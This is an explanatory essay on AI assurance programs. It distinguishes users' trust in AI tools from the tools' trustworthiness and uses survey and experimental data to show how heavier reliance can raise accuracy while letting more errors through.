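# Raising user trust and raising trustworthiness in AI assurance programs

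## What is the difference between trust in an AI system and its trustworthiness?

AI assurance is the work of assessing how far people should depend on artificial intelligence (AI) systems and telling others the result. An AI assurance program organises that work for a company, an industry or a country, through testing, audit, documentation or certification. Many programs justify the expense by the trust they expect to create, since people are more likely to adopt a system they trust. But trust is an attitude of users, while trustworthiness depends on how the system performs and how the people behind it behave. Either can rise or fall without the other, so users may follow the mistakes of a poor system they trust too much or reject useful help from a good one they trust too little.

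A recent experiment on medical diagnosis shows that users can trust an AI system more without the system being more trustworthy. Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, asked 22 clinicians to diagnose 40 cases each of difficult lung lesions with advice from a conversational AI. The researchers set the AI's error rate at a lower and a higher level, and at each level they varied how the screen presented its reasoning: as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table, or text with the key evidence highlighted. The clinicians gave the highlighted text their highest trust ratings, but their diagnoses were not significantly more accurate with it than with any other format. Their accuracy did differ with the AI's error rate. They got 97.5% of cases right when the AI erred less and 95.5% when it erred more, a gap of about nine answers in 440.

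Because the study was small and scores were close to perfect, a modest benefit from one of the formats would have been hard to detect. Highlighting could not improve the advice itself, because the researchers had set in advance how often it would be wrong.

Trust and decision quality can also improve together. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) found that dermatologists trusted a skin-cancer tool more when its suggestions came with explanations. A later study of 76 dermatologists, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found that such explanations raised balanced accuracy from 79.9% to 82.7%, although 20 of the 76 did worse. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of melanomas caught and the share of harmless moles cleared. A hospital with only trust ratings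 could not tell whether its doctors were like the lung clinicians or the dermatologists.

### Four things that move separately

Trust is a user's expectation that a system will serve their goals when something is at stake. Researchers usually measure it with questionnaires. Reliance is how often users use the system and act on its output. Reliability is how often the output is correct on the tasks people use the system for, which may differ from the tasks the developer tested it on. Trustworthiness is whether the system and the people behind it deserve reliance. It includes reliability, security, honesty about limits, and having someone who answers for failures.

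The table gives four invented events at a hospital with a diagnostic tool.

| Event | Trust | Reliance | Reliability | Trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cleaner screen design makes doctors think better of the tool, but they use it as before | Up | Same | Same | Same |
| Staff cuts leave doctors less time to question the tool's findings | Same | Up | Same | Same |
| A new scanner produces images that the tool reads badly, and nobody notices | Same | Same | Down | Down |
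| The vendor stops telling customers about faults it knows of | Same | Same | Same | Down |

The only fixed link is that lower reliability means lower trustworthiness, because reliability is part of trustworthiness. The new scanner therefore lowers both, but a vendor can become less trustworthy while the tool's output stays just as good.

*Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies in which people report trusting an AI system but do not use it, perhaps because the technology makes them anxious or the risk looks high. There is less evidence for the opposite pattern, but it is a bigger problem for anyone who relies on questionnaires. In one cross-cultural study, people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, yet changed their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. Everett and colleagues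 also point out that a widely used scale asks about a system's reliability and integrity together, so a single score may mix a judgement of performance with a judgement of character.

### O'Neill's case against aiming for more trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill had made the general argument well before AI assurance existed. Her 2002 Reith Lectures, part of an annual BBC series, challenged the "crisis of trust" that British opinion polls seemed to reveal. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill (2002) argued that people answering these polls have to average over distinctions they draw carefully in ordinary life. Someone may trust a family doctor to treat a sore throat but not a heart attack, and an answer to a question about "doctors" can't show that difference.

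O'Neill then compared what people say with what they do. Many people who say they distrust food producers or drug companies still eat their food and take their medicines, though alternatives exist. When people could opt out but don't, O'Neill takes their conduct as better evidence of trust than their answers to a pollster. Conduct is poor evidence either way if people have no choice. For example, if a hospital requires its doctors to open an AI diagnostic tool for every scan, login figures can't be used to tell whether the doctors trust it.

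She argues that people need trust only where there are no guarantees or proofs, so they will sometimes trust the wrong person. The sensible aim is therefore to trust in the right places. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she said in the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, giving the example of investors who trusted the fraudster Bernard Madoff with their savings. She gives equal weight to the opposite mistake, citing parents who wrongly feared the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and so exposed their own and other people's children to measles.

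In *Linking Trust to Trustworthiness* (2018), O'Neill argues that knowing how much other people trust something is useful to those who want to influence them, such as advertisers and political parties. It gives little or no help to a person deciding whether to trust, because the other people may be wrong. That person needs evidence of honesty, competence and reliability. By this reasoning, a survey showing that 80% of doctors trust a diagnostic tool is useful to the vendor's sales team, but a doctor deciding whether to rely on the tool for a patient would be better served by its error rate on similar patients.

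O'Neill argues in *What makes a Good Auditor?* that audit should give institutions a reason to behave well and give outsiders evidence they can use to decide whether to trust those institutions. An audit system can do the first and fail at the second. Her example is the medical consent form, which is so long and technical that patients sign it without understanding it, even when their doctors are trustworthy. She thinks audit that leads people to trust the untrustworthy is not worth having.

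One part of O'Neill's argument is weaker than the rest. She observes that accountability measures multiplied over the same decades in which polls recorded falling trust, and she suspects that these measures are the wrong remedy. This is a correlation, and it relies on polls she has just taught her listeners to doubt. She can fairly reply that she is judging accountability by its stated aim of restoring trust. Either way, her main argument needs only the premise that trust and distrust can both be misplaced, with harmful results.

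### Calibration, misuse and disuse

Engineers who study automation reached a similar view by examining accidents. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) opens with two. Pilots who trusted their autopilot failed to take manual control even as it crashed their Airbus A320. On the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, the navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Lee and See contrast these cases with paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. In their account, trust is an attitude shaped by beliefs about the machine. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances permit. For example, an operator who trusts a system may not have time to switch it on.

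Lee and See want users' trust to match what the system can do, and they call this match calibration. It can be measured by comparing how reliable users think the system is with how reliable it actually is. Trust above the system's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust. They also require resolution, which is how finely trust follows differences in capability. Suppose a tool is right on 90% of clear scans and 60% of blurred ones, and a doctor sees equal numbers of each. If she thinks it is right 75% of the time on every scan, her overall estimate is correct, so a survey that asked only for that estimate would miss that she trusts the tool too much on blurred scans and too little on clear ones.

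Lee and See's advice to designers in "Trust in Automation" opens with "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust". They acknowledge that the best-performing algorithm may be so complex that nobody can tell when to doubt it, and that a simpler, less capable machine may sometimes give better results because its users understand its limits. They left open how far interface design and training could reduce this trade-off.

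Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named the two kinds of failure misuse, meaning overreliance on automation, and disuse, meaning neglect of it. Misuse can take the form of poor monitoring or of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking other available evidence. Disuse commonly begins with false alarms, which can outnumber real ones when a condition is rare. If a dangerous condition affects one patient in 1,000, and an alarm catches every case but also sounds for 1% of patients without the condition, it will sound about eleven times per 1,000 patients, and about ten of those alarms will be false. Nurses may reasonably learn to ignore such an alarm, but they will then eventually ignore a real one. Parasuraman and Riley trace many such cases to designers who set the alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the condition is.

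They also argue that designers and managers commit what they call "abuse of automation" when they automate a task without due regard for how this will affect human performance, leaving people with whatever duties the machine cannot do. This can encourage both misuse and disuse. The concept is useful because it counters the habit of blaming users for every error.

### Counting acceptances

Evaluators can measure misuse and disuse once they know which outputs were correct. Correct acceptance is the share of correct outputs that users accept, and wrong acceptance is the share of incorrect outputs that they accept. If a tool reads ten scans and gets eight right, and four doctors each review all ten, correct acceptance is calculated from 32 reviews and wrong acceptance from the other 8.

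| Doctor | Correct outputs accepted (of 8) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 2) | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams checks some findings | 6 | 1 | 75% | 50% | 25 points |
| Baker accepts everything | 8 | 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Clark rejects half, whatever they show | 4 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Davis catches the errors | 8 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100 points |

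The tool's reliability is 80% throughout. The gap between the two rates shows discrimination, the ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, which can also be measured more formally. Baker and Clark show no discrimination, though they look like opposites. Baker accepts incorrect output (overreliance), while Clark does so too but also rejects much of the correct output (underreliance). A manager who counts only accepted outputs sees seven, ten, five and eight, and concludes that Baker is using the tool best.

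If a new interface led Adams to accept the same outputs as Baker, she would accept ten instead of seven. Two of the three extra acceptances would be correct and one would be a mistake. Whether patients would benefit depends on what Adams decides when she rejects an output and on which kind of error does more harm.

Experimenters can fill in such a table because they choose the cases. A working hospital often doesn't know which outputs are wrong until much later, if ever. One remedy is the seeded error, an output known to be wrong that the hospital places among real ones to see whether users catch it.

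### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers think that the phrase "trust in AI" is a mistake. Philosophical work on trust deals mostly with trust between persons, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, and it is not obvious that the concept applies to software. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, criticizes the European Commission's expert group on AI, whose 2019 guidelines ascribed trustworthiness to the technology as well as to its makers. On his analysis, trusting someone involves confidence in them, a belief in their competence, vulnerability to what they do, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief that they will act out of goodwill or because they ought to. An AI system can meet the first three conditions but not the last two, because it has no goodwill and cannot be held responsible, so people can rely on it but not trust it. Ryan worries that talk of trusting the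 machine draws attention away from the people who built it and chose to use it.

One objection is that people trust animals and institutions, which are not persons either. Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, answers that the function of trust is to help people cope with their vulnerability to others, which it can do because the trusted party is able to respond to being trusted. He argues that animals and institutions can respond in this way, but narrow AI systems (those built for particular tasks) cannot. The argument fits a tumour detector well, but it is less clear how it applies to a general-purpose chatbot, which adjusts its replies when a user confides that a great deal depends on them. Al's defenders would have to explain why this does not count as responding to being trusted.

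Other philosophers think the demand for goodwill is modelled too closely on human beings. On one rival account, something is trustworthy if it is disposed to meet its obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its function. On this view, a cancer detector whose designers forgot the most common tumours is not trustworthy, even if it works exactly as designed, because it fails at what cancer detectors are for. The account also explains why safety belongs on most official lists of what makes AI trustworthy. Ryan would presumably say that it describes only reliability. The disagreement is about whether trust requires someone who could let you down morally, which can't be settled by measuring a machine's accuracy.

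Users trust AI systems whether or not philosophers think they should. Everett and colleagues cite early evidence that people find it natural to say "I trust the AI" and odd to say "I trust the moon". This trust may influence what people do with the next output, even if Ryan is right to call it misplaced. Ryan's worry about responsibility has some experimental support. In a simulated drone-strike task that Everett and colleagues describe, participants felt less responsible for their decisions when an AI had assisted them. An assurance program that adopted Ryan's view would drop the word "trust" from its questionnaires and name a person responsible for the tool's mistakes, but it would still need to measure how many of those mistakes its doctors accept.

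## What do AI assurance programs try to raise?

Governments that pay for AI assurance usually hope it will lead more people and businesses to use AI. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), assurance "can increase confidence in AI systems, supporting AI adoption and economic growth" because it offers ways to measure, evaluate and communicate the systems' trustworthiness.

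The sentence presents confidence as a result of trustworthiness, but an honest test of a bad system should lower people's confidence in it. If many of the systems on sale are bad, good assurance could reduce adoption until their makers fix them. The government may well expect vendors to make those fixes, but it does not say how much of the extra confidence should come from better systems and how much from people thinking better of the same ones.

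The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which produced the roadmap, made a stronger claim in its statement to Parliament on the same day. According to DSIT's *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (2025), a world-leading assurance market "will build confidence in and drive adoption of AI". This claim uses "will" instead of "can" and attributes confidence to the existence of a market rather than to test results.

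### What the British plan counts

The roadmap's headline figure is the size of the assurance market. The UK government counts 524 companies in it and values it at £1.01 billion in gross value added (what firms produce minus what they buy to produce it) in 2024. It says the figure could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country overcomes the barriers to AI adoption, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years.

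Other versions of this forecast exist. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) dates it to 2030. A director of techUK, the technology industry's trade association, has spoken of six-fold growth, which fits an older government forecast of about £6.5 billion.

The forecast is partly circular because the assurance firms can reach £18.8 billion only if adoption rises, and the government is counting on those same firms to raise it. Gross value added is also a poor guide to quality, since a firm that sells worthless certificates contributes as much to it as a firm that sells careful tests if their prices and costs are the same.

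The government describes the quality of AI assurance goods and services as "currently unclear". Certificates of competence in AI assurance exist, but their quality is hard to judge, and no organisation accredited by the UK Accreditation Service (UKAS), the national body that checks certifiers, issues one. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. Assurance firms often can't get the information they need, because the companies they assess are reluctant to share training data or other commercial secrets.

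The government considered certifying or registering the people who do assurance work, certifying the processes they use (such as bias audits), or accrediting their firms. It chose to start with the people because it judged the market too immature for the other two options. It also worried that certifying processes now might suggest a consensus on good practice that does not exist. It wrote that certifying AI products themselves was "beyond the scope of this work".

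Suppose the plan succeeds and a hospital wants to buy a diagnostic tool. The hospital could find out that the person who assessed the tool is on a professional register and follows a code of ethics. It could not find out from the register how often the tool misses tumours. For that it would need the assessor's report, and the vendor might not share it. The government's order of work is still defensible, since a product certificate would be worth little if nobody competent had done the testing. But it means that the plan could meet its own goals for years before buyers learn anything new about a particular product. (What existing certificates reveal is the subject of a later section.)

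### What the consortium has done

The roadmap promised a consortium to build an assurance profession, and the consortium started work in June 2026 for an initial term of one year. BCS, the professional body for computing in Britain, leads it. The other members include UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of data and AI.

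BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* lists what the consortium is to deliver in its first year:

- a framework of skills and competencies
- a voluntary code of ethics, with a process for registering practitioners
- a statement of the information that assurers need from the companies they assess
- recommendations on data standards and on fitting in with other countries' rules
- recommendations on how the profession should grow

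None of these measures how often assurers catch a faulty system. The National Physical Laboratory may come closer to measuring this, since it is setting up a Centre for AI Measurement. In BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the laboratory's chief executive, Peter Thompson, said that claims about AI's safety and performance need consistent, independent testing. DSIT also has an £11 million fund for new assurance methods. The OECD's *UK AI Assurance Innovation Fund* (2026) listed the fund as active in July.

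By September the consortium was still at an early stage. Emma Logan, the deputy president of BCS, said in a speech that it was helping to build "some of the foundations for this emerging profession" (O'Sullivan, 2026, *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*).

In a BCS poll reported by the Engineering Council, 75% of respondents said they would trust an IT professional more if that person were on a public register and accountable to a code of conduct. This is evidence that registration would raise trust, although respondents were predicting their own attitudes. The result would be just as useful to someone running a lax register as to someone running a strict one.

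Ministers' emphasis may be changing. Kanishka Narayan, who announced the consortium, said in June that Britons need to be able to trust AI if they are to seize its benefits. In October, after joining the cabinet, he called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority" in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). The speech dealt mainly with the dangers of advanced AI, and he did not withdraw the adoption goal. But measuring progress towards a safety goal requires counts of failures and injuries, which the size of the assurance market doesn't provide.

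### How other programs describe success

The European Union's AI Act is also meant to increase adoption. Its first article lists among its purposes to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence" while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission named lack of trust as a main factor holding back the use of AI in the 2020 white paper that preceded the Act. The Act requires the Commission to review how the law is working, with particular attention to national authorities' resources, the penalties they impose, technical standards, and the number of companies entering the market.

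The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 as voluntary guidance for organisations that build or use AI. NIST expects good risk management to make systems more trustworthy and public trust to follow, which is the better order. It treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other parts of trustworthiness. It encourages organisations to check periodically whether the framework has improved their risk management, but it left measuring gains in trustworthiness itself to future work.

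Singapore's AI Verify, launched in 2022, is a testing framework and software toolkit that companies can run on their own systems. It is meant to build trust by letting companies show customers how their systems perform. Its makers set no ethical standards and warn that a tested system may still be biased or unsafe, so buyers must judge the results for themselves. In 2025 the foundation behind AI Verify began a pilot that, according to the UK government, pairs assurance firms with organisations deploying generative AI. This pilot comes closest to measuring how reliably a system does the work people use it for.

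All these programs treat trustworthiness as a goal. But a program could do well on any of the success measures described here, including market size and penalties, while its users kept accepting as many wrong outputs as before.

### The case for raising trust

There are good reasons to want users to trust some AI systems more. If doctors reject a diagnostic tool that spots a disease better than they do, as the paper mill operators Lee and See describe rejected their controllers, patients are worse off. Evidence that persuades the doctors to use the tool is then worth paying for.

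Buyers also have trouble judging quality before they buy. In 1970 the economist George Akerlof used the second-hand car market to show how this can drive good products out of a market. Suppose half the diagnostic tools on sale are good, and each is worth £100,000 to a hospital and costs £70,000 to supply. The other half are bad, and each is worth £20,000 and costs £10,000. A hospital that can't tell them apart will pay at most the average value, £60,000. That is less than a good tool costs to supply, so the makers of good tools leave. Once hospitals notice that only bad tools remain, they will pay no more than £20,000. Each hospital has missed out on a good tool worth £30,000 more than it would have cost to supply.

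An assessor who could identify the good tools would solve the problem. Hospitals would pay up to £100,000 for a tool that passed, and its maker could stay in business. Hospitals would trust the tools that passed more and the rest less. If instead every vendor could buy the assessor's seal, and hospitals believed in it, hospitals might pay £100,000 for a tool worth £20,000. Trust would rise across the market, but hospitals would be worse off. So Akerlof's argument supports assurance to the extent that assurance separates good products from bad ones.

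A hospital that can't judge a tool may not be able to judge an assessor either. This is the best argument for the British plan's focus on the assurance profession. The government says that checks on assurers would give customers "a shortcut to assess the credibility of an assurance firm's claims". Cavanaugh and Camilleri want to go further in areas such as critical infrastructure. They propose that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, help set requirements for assurance firms, and that UKAS certify the firms that meet them.

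Buyers seem to want this kind of help. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), investors are asking for evidence of assurance before they commit money, and insurers are considering it when they decide what to cover. Logan said in her September speech that businesses want to know whether they can believe their suppliers. Both organisations have an interest in a larger assurance profession, but the demand they describe is plausible. It is a demand for information, since an investor who asks for an audit wants to be able to turn down a bad company. techUK says assurance provides "justified trust", which is a higher standard than confidence.

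### Is an acceptable risk a reason to trust?

In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024), Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue that the EU has confused trustworthy AI with AI whose risks are acceptable. The Act bans some uses. For those it classes as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, it requires the provider to reduce the risks to an acceptable level. A system that meets this and the Act's other requirements can go on sale as trustworthy AI.

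In a hypothetical case, a benefits office uses an AI system to look for fraud, and the system wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants. Officials might find this acceptable because the system saves money. A claimant who could lose a month's income might reasonably refuse to trust it, and would want to know how quickly the office corrects mistakes and whether anyone there will listen. The officials and the claimant could agree about the system's accuracy and still disagree about whether it deserves trust.

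Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt also reviewed research on trust in public institutions and in their use of AI. They concluded that the EU's idea of trust is too simple and that its policy is not certain to win citizens' trust. They warned that people's trust may not match the trustworthiness of the systems in use, which is the problem of calibration that Lee and See described for individual operators.

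The Act's tolerance of some risk can be defended as normal for safety law, since every car and medicine carries some risk and a regulator who demanded none would approve nothing. The Act also requires more than low risk, including good data, records and human oversight. These points justify the rules better than they justify the label "trustworthy". If a regulator allows a tool to miss up to 5% of tumours, a tool that misses 4.9% and a tool that misses 0.5% both pass. A doctor should rely more on the second tool, but the label doesn't distinguish between them.

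### Does distrust hold back use?

The British and European plans both assume that people would use AI more if they trusted it more. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, wrote in the foreword to the UK government's *Interim government response to the AI Champions’ AI Adoption Plans* (2026) that AI will spread widely only if people are confident that it is safe and have support through the changes it brings. The same document reports that the most common barrier for firms, cited by 71%, is that they have not identified a use for AI, while 60% cite a lack of skills. Firms also cite ethical concerns, cost and unclear rules.

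*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, is the largest survey to measure both trust and use, covering 48,340 people in 47 countries. It defined trust as willingness to rely on an AI system's output or to share information with the system. Of the respondents, 66% intentionally used AI regularly, while 46% were willing to trust it. At least a fifth of respondents were therefore regular users who were unwilling to trust AI or undecided about it.

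People who trusted AI more tended to use it more. The correlation was 0.48, so differences in trust could statistically account for about 23% of the differences in use. Trust may lead to use, but people may also come to trust tools they have found helpful, or a third factor, such as training, may encourage both. A survey taken at one moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Changes over time fit the official premise less well. Gillespie and colleagues had already surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, so they could compare the earlier and later answers.

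| Employees in 17 countries | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Say their organisation uses AI | 34% | 71% |
| Use AI at work themselves | 54% | 67% |
| Average trust in AI at work (scale of 1 to 7) | 4.5 | 4.3 |

Use of AI rose quickly even as trust slipped, though it might have risen faster if trust had held up. The pattern is sharper among software developers. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 84% used AI tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, yet more distrusted the tools' accuracy (46%) than trusted it (33%).

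Gillespie and colleagues suggest that employees adjusted their trust to a more realistic level after encountering the tools' errors. But the survey did not measure how reliable the tools were, so it can't show whether trust moved closer to the level their reliability justified or further from it.

The researchers also asked the 27% of employees who never used AI at work why they didn't. The most common reason, given by 58%, was that AI tools were not helpful or necessary for their job. Only 12% of these non-users said they did not trust the tools, which is about 3% of all employees. Some who gave other answers may also distrust the tools, such as the 19% who preferred to work without AI. Counting all of that 19% would raise the total to at most about 8% of employees. The question also leaves out people who use AI but would use it more if they trusted it.

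Most of this evidence concerns everyday office work, and 70% of the employees who used AI at work used free public tools. Someone who distrusts a chatbot can try it at little risk and ignore a bad answer. A hospital choosing a diagnostic system has to commit money and expose patients to the system before it knows how well it works, so distrust could easily stop the hospital from adopting one. The official premise is therefore more believable for expensive or dangerous uses of AI than for AI adoption in general.

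Assurance would probably raise trust. In the Melbourne study, 83% of people said they would be more willing to trust an AI system with safeguards such as accuracy monitoring, human oversight or clear accountability. Independent third-party assurance, which the British roadmap promotes, was the least persuasive of the eight safeguards listed, though 74% still said it would help. The question did not specify what the assurer had found. KPMG, which sells assurance services, helped fund the study, but the university team ran the research independently.

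For people who already use AI, greater trust could make things worse. Among employees asked about their use of AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it (24% rarely, and 42% sometimes or more often), and 56% said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. These figures are self-reported, and skipping a check on a low-stakes email may be sensible. But an employee who already passes on AI output unread can't check it any less. If a certificate makes her trust the tool more, she will probably use it for more of her work, including work where a mistake does more harm.

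## When does heavier reliance help, and when does it do harm?

Someone who accepts more of an AI tool's output will usually accept more of its correct answers and more of its mistakes. Whether this leaves her better off depends on the proportion of each and on how much harm each mistake does. For tasks with only two possible answers, such as whether to order a biopsy, simple arithmetic is enough to work out the net effect.

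### Two ways to be right

Let r be the tool's reliability, a the user's correct acceptance and w her wrong acceptance. She can reach the right answer by accepting a correct output, which happens in r·a of all cases. She can also reach it by rejecting an incorrect output, because only the right answer is then left. This gives

accuracy = r·a + (1 − r)(1 − w)

The mistakes that get past her are

accepted errors per use = (1 − r)·w

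The four doctors in the first section used a tool that was right 80% of the time. Adams accepted 75% of its correct outputs and 50% of its incorrect ones, so her accuracy was 70%. If a new interface made her accept everything, as Baker did, her accuracy would rise to 80%, but her accepted errors would double from 100 to 200 per 1,000 scans. The same interface would lower Davis's accuracy from 100% to 80%, because Davis had caught every error.

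If a task has more than two possible answers, a person who rejects a wrong output can still answer incorrectly. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people working on hard questions adopted 77% of the AI's correct suggestions and 61% of its wrong ones. When they rejected a wrong suggestion, they answered correctly only 28.9% of the time. The accuracy formula therefore overstates the benefit of rejection in such tasks, but the formula for accepted errors still works.

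Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use similar arithmetic to show that accuracy can rise without any improvement in users' judgement. If users can't tell correct outputs from incorrect ones, a and w are equal, and accuracy rises in a straight line as they accept more, provided the tool is right more than half the time. If the tool is right 70% of the time, such users will be right in 58% of cases when they accept 70% of its outputs at random, and in 70% of cases when they accept everything, the most they can achieve.

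A doctor who knows that a tool is right 70% of the time, but cannot tell when, should accept all its output if accepting a wrong answer and rejecting a right one are equally harmful. Calibrated trust therefore does not mean accepting the same share of outputs as the tool gets right.

Most people have some idea of when they are likely to be wrong. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who defers to the AI on the cases she is least sure about, then on progressively easier ones. Heavier reliance raises her accuracy as long as the AI is more likely than she is to be right about the next case. Her accuracy peaks when both are equally likely to be right, and relying on the AI beyond that point lowers it.

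### The used-car experiment

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested how the display of AI advice changes both acceptance rates. They recruited 240 non-professionals in Germany and Austria who had experience buying or evaluating used cars. Each person saw 16 real listings, with photographs, specifications and an asking price, and judged whether each price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had determined the correct answers beforehand.

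The advice came from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1. It assessed each car once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both together, and the combined verdict served as the advice. The researchers chose the listings so that it was right for exactly 12 of each person's 16 cars.

The researchers randomly assigned 60 people to each of four displays. The plainest showed only the overall verdict. The others added the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, a written explanation, or both.

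| Display | Correct acceptance | Wrong acceptance | Distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 12 points | 61.8% |
| With separate verdicts | 72.1% | 63.8% | 8 points | 63.1% |
| With an explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 12 points | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 13 points | 66.9% |

People with the richest display were right about five percentage points more often than people with the plainest, but they caught fewer of the AI's errors (35.4% compared with 43.8%). Their ability to tell the AI's correct verdicts from its wrong ones hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement came from agreeing with the AI more. Every group also did worse than the AI, which was right 75% of the time, so accepting all its verdicts would have beaten even the best group's average.

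The rise in correct acceptance is well supported, but the rise in wrong acceptance is less certain because each person saw only four wrong verdicts. Mishra and colleagues found no detectable difference in wrong acceptance when they compared all four displays. They did find one when they compared the two displays that showed separate verdicts with the two that didn't. The share of errors caught fell from 41.9% to 35.8%, a difference that chance would produce about 4% of the time. Explanations had no detectable effect on the share of errors caught. (Other experiments on explanations are the subject of a later section.)

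Showing people the separate verdicts seems to have reassured them. When the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing them raised acceptance of the AI's correct answers from 70.8% to 80.0% and of its wrong answers from 62.5% to 75.0%. When the verdicts conflicted, showing the conflict had almost no effect. Agreement was not evidence that the AI was right, because the researchers had fixed its accuracy at 75% whether the verdicts agreed or conflicted. Both verdicts came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice.

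*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a similar effect in teams that answered questions with AI help. Teams that started with the right answer switched to a wrong one only 1.7% of the time, but more than 10% of the time when several AIs agreed on the wrong answer.

The used-car experiment had no group that worked without AI, so it can't show whether the advice helped. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites older research suggesting that an aid may be worse than none if its reliability is below roughly 70–75%, and the AI in this experiment was close to that level. The participants also received a fixed fee and no feedback on their answers. People who face the consequences of their decisions might check more carefully.

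### Where the gain becomes a loss

Over 1,000 uses, the richest display would lead people to accept about 72 more correct outputs and 21 more incorrect ones than the plainest, a net gain of 51 right decisions. If the tool got worse and the acceptance rates stayed the same, this gain would shrink because fewer outputs would be correct. The richest display raises the acceptance rate by 9.6 points for correct outputs (a) and 8.4 points for incorrect ones (w), so the two effects cancel when the share of correct outputs (r) is 8.4 / (9.6 + 8.4), or about 47%. Below that level, the richest display lowers accuracy.

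In a two-option task, a tool that is right less than half the time is worse than a coin toss. The richer display would therefore raise accuracy with almost any tool worth buying, but so would a display that only made people agree with the tool more often. If a vendor reports that a new interface made users more accurate, that does not show that the interface helps them notice errors.

The calculation also assumes that accepting a wrong output does as much harm as rejecting a right one. At 75% reliability, the richer display does net harm if accepting a wrong output is more than about 3.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one (72 divided by 21). This threshold is rough because, if the decisions are treated as independent, the rise in wrong acceptance could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 17 points. At 17 points the threshold would be only 1.7, and at zero there would be no threshold.

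Without follow-up, rejecting a correct output and accepting a wrong one both end in a wrong answer. But if a hospital sends every rejected output to a second doctor, rejecting a correct output may take ten minutes of that doctor's time, while an accepted error goes straight to the patient. Accepting an error could then easily do far more than 3.4 times as much harm as rejecting a correct output.

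Heavier reliance is also riskier for people who judge well. For example, a radiologist who accepts 95% of a tool's correct outputs and 20% of its incorrect ones would be about 91% accurate with a tool that is right 75% of the time. A more persuasive interface could raise her acceptance of correct outputs by at most 5 percentage points, but her acceptance of incorrect ones by up to 80. If the two rates became 98% and 50%, her accuracy would fall to 86%, and the tool would have to be right more than about 91% of the time for the new interface to help her. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Beyond AI advice*, using a model of advice-taking, that accepting more advice helps when the AI is more accurate than the person but can hurt when the person is more accurate.

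### When reliance outruns reliability

An assurance program may improve a tool while also persuading people to rely on it more. The added reliance outweighs the improvement when people accept more errors per use. This happens when wrong acceptance, the share of the tool's errors that people accept, grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. In the used-car experiment, wrong acceptance grew by a factor of 1.15 from the plainest display to the richest. The table shows how much the tool would have to improve to offset this.

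| Situation | Reliability | Wrong acceptance | Accepted errors per 1,000 uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainest display | 75% | 56.2% | 141 | 61.8% |
| Richest display, same tool | 75% | 64.6% | 162 | 66.9% |
| Richest display, slightly better tool | 77% | 64.6% | 149 | 67.7% |
| Richest display, break-even tool | 78.2% | 64.6% | 141 | 68.2% |
| Much better tool, users accept everything | 86% | 100% | 140 | 86.0% |

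If the tool's reliability rose from 75% to 77%, its users would be right more often, but they would accept about 149 errors instead of 141. Reliability would have to reach about 78% to keep accepted errors at 141. At 86%, the tool would make so few errors that users couldn't accept more than 141 even if nobody checked anything.

Accuracy rises at every step in the table, so users can make better decisions overall even when their reliance grows faster than the tool's reliability. The warning concerns how well people catch the tool's mistakes, which matters most where an organisation or the law counts on them to stop those mistakes.

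The number of uses matters too. If a certificate persuades a hospital to use a tool for twice as many scans, the number of accepted errors doubles even if every rate stays the same. The fair comparison is between the additional errors and the mistakes doctors would have made reading those extra scans unaided.

### The case for relying more on better models

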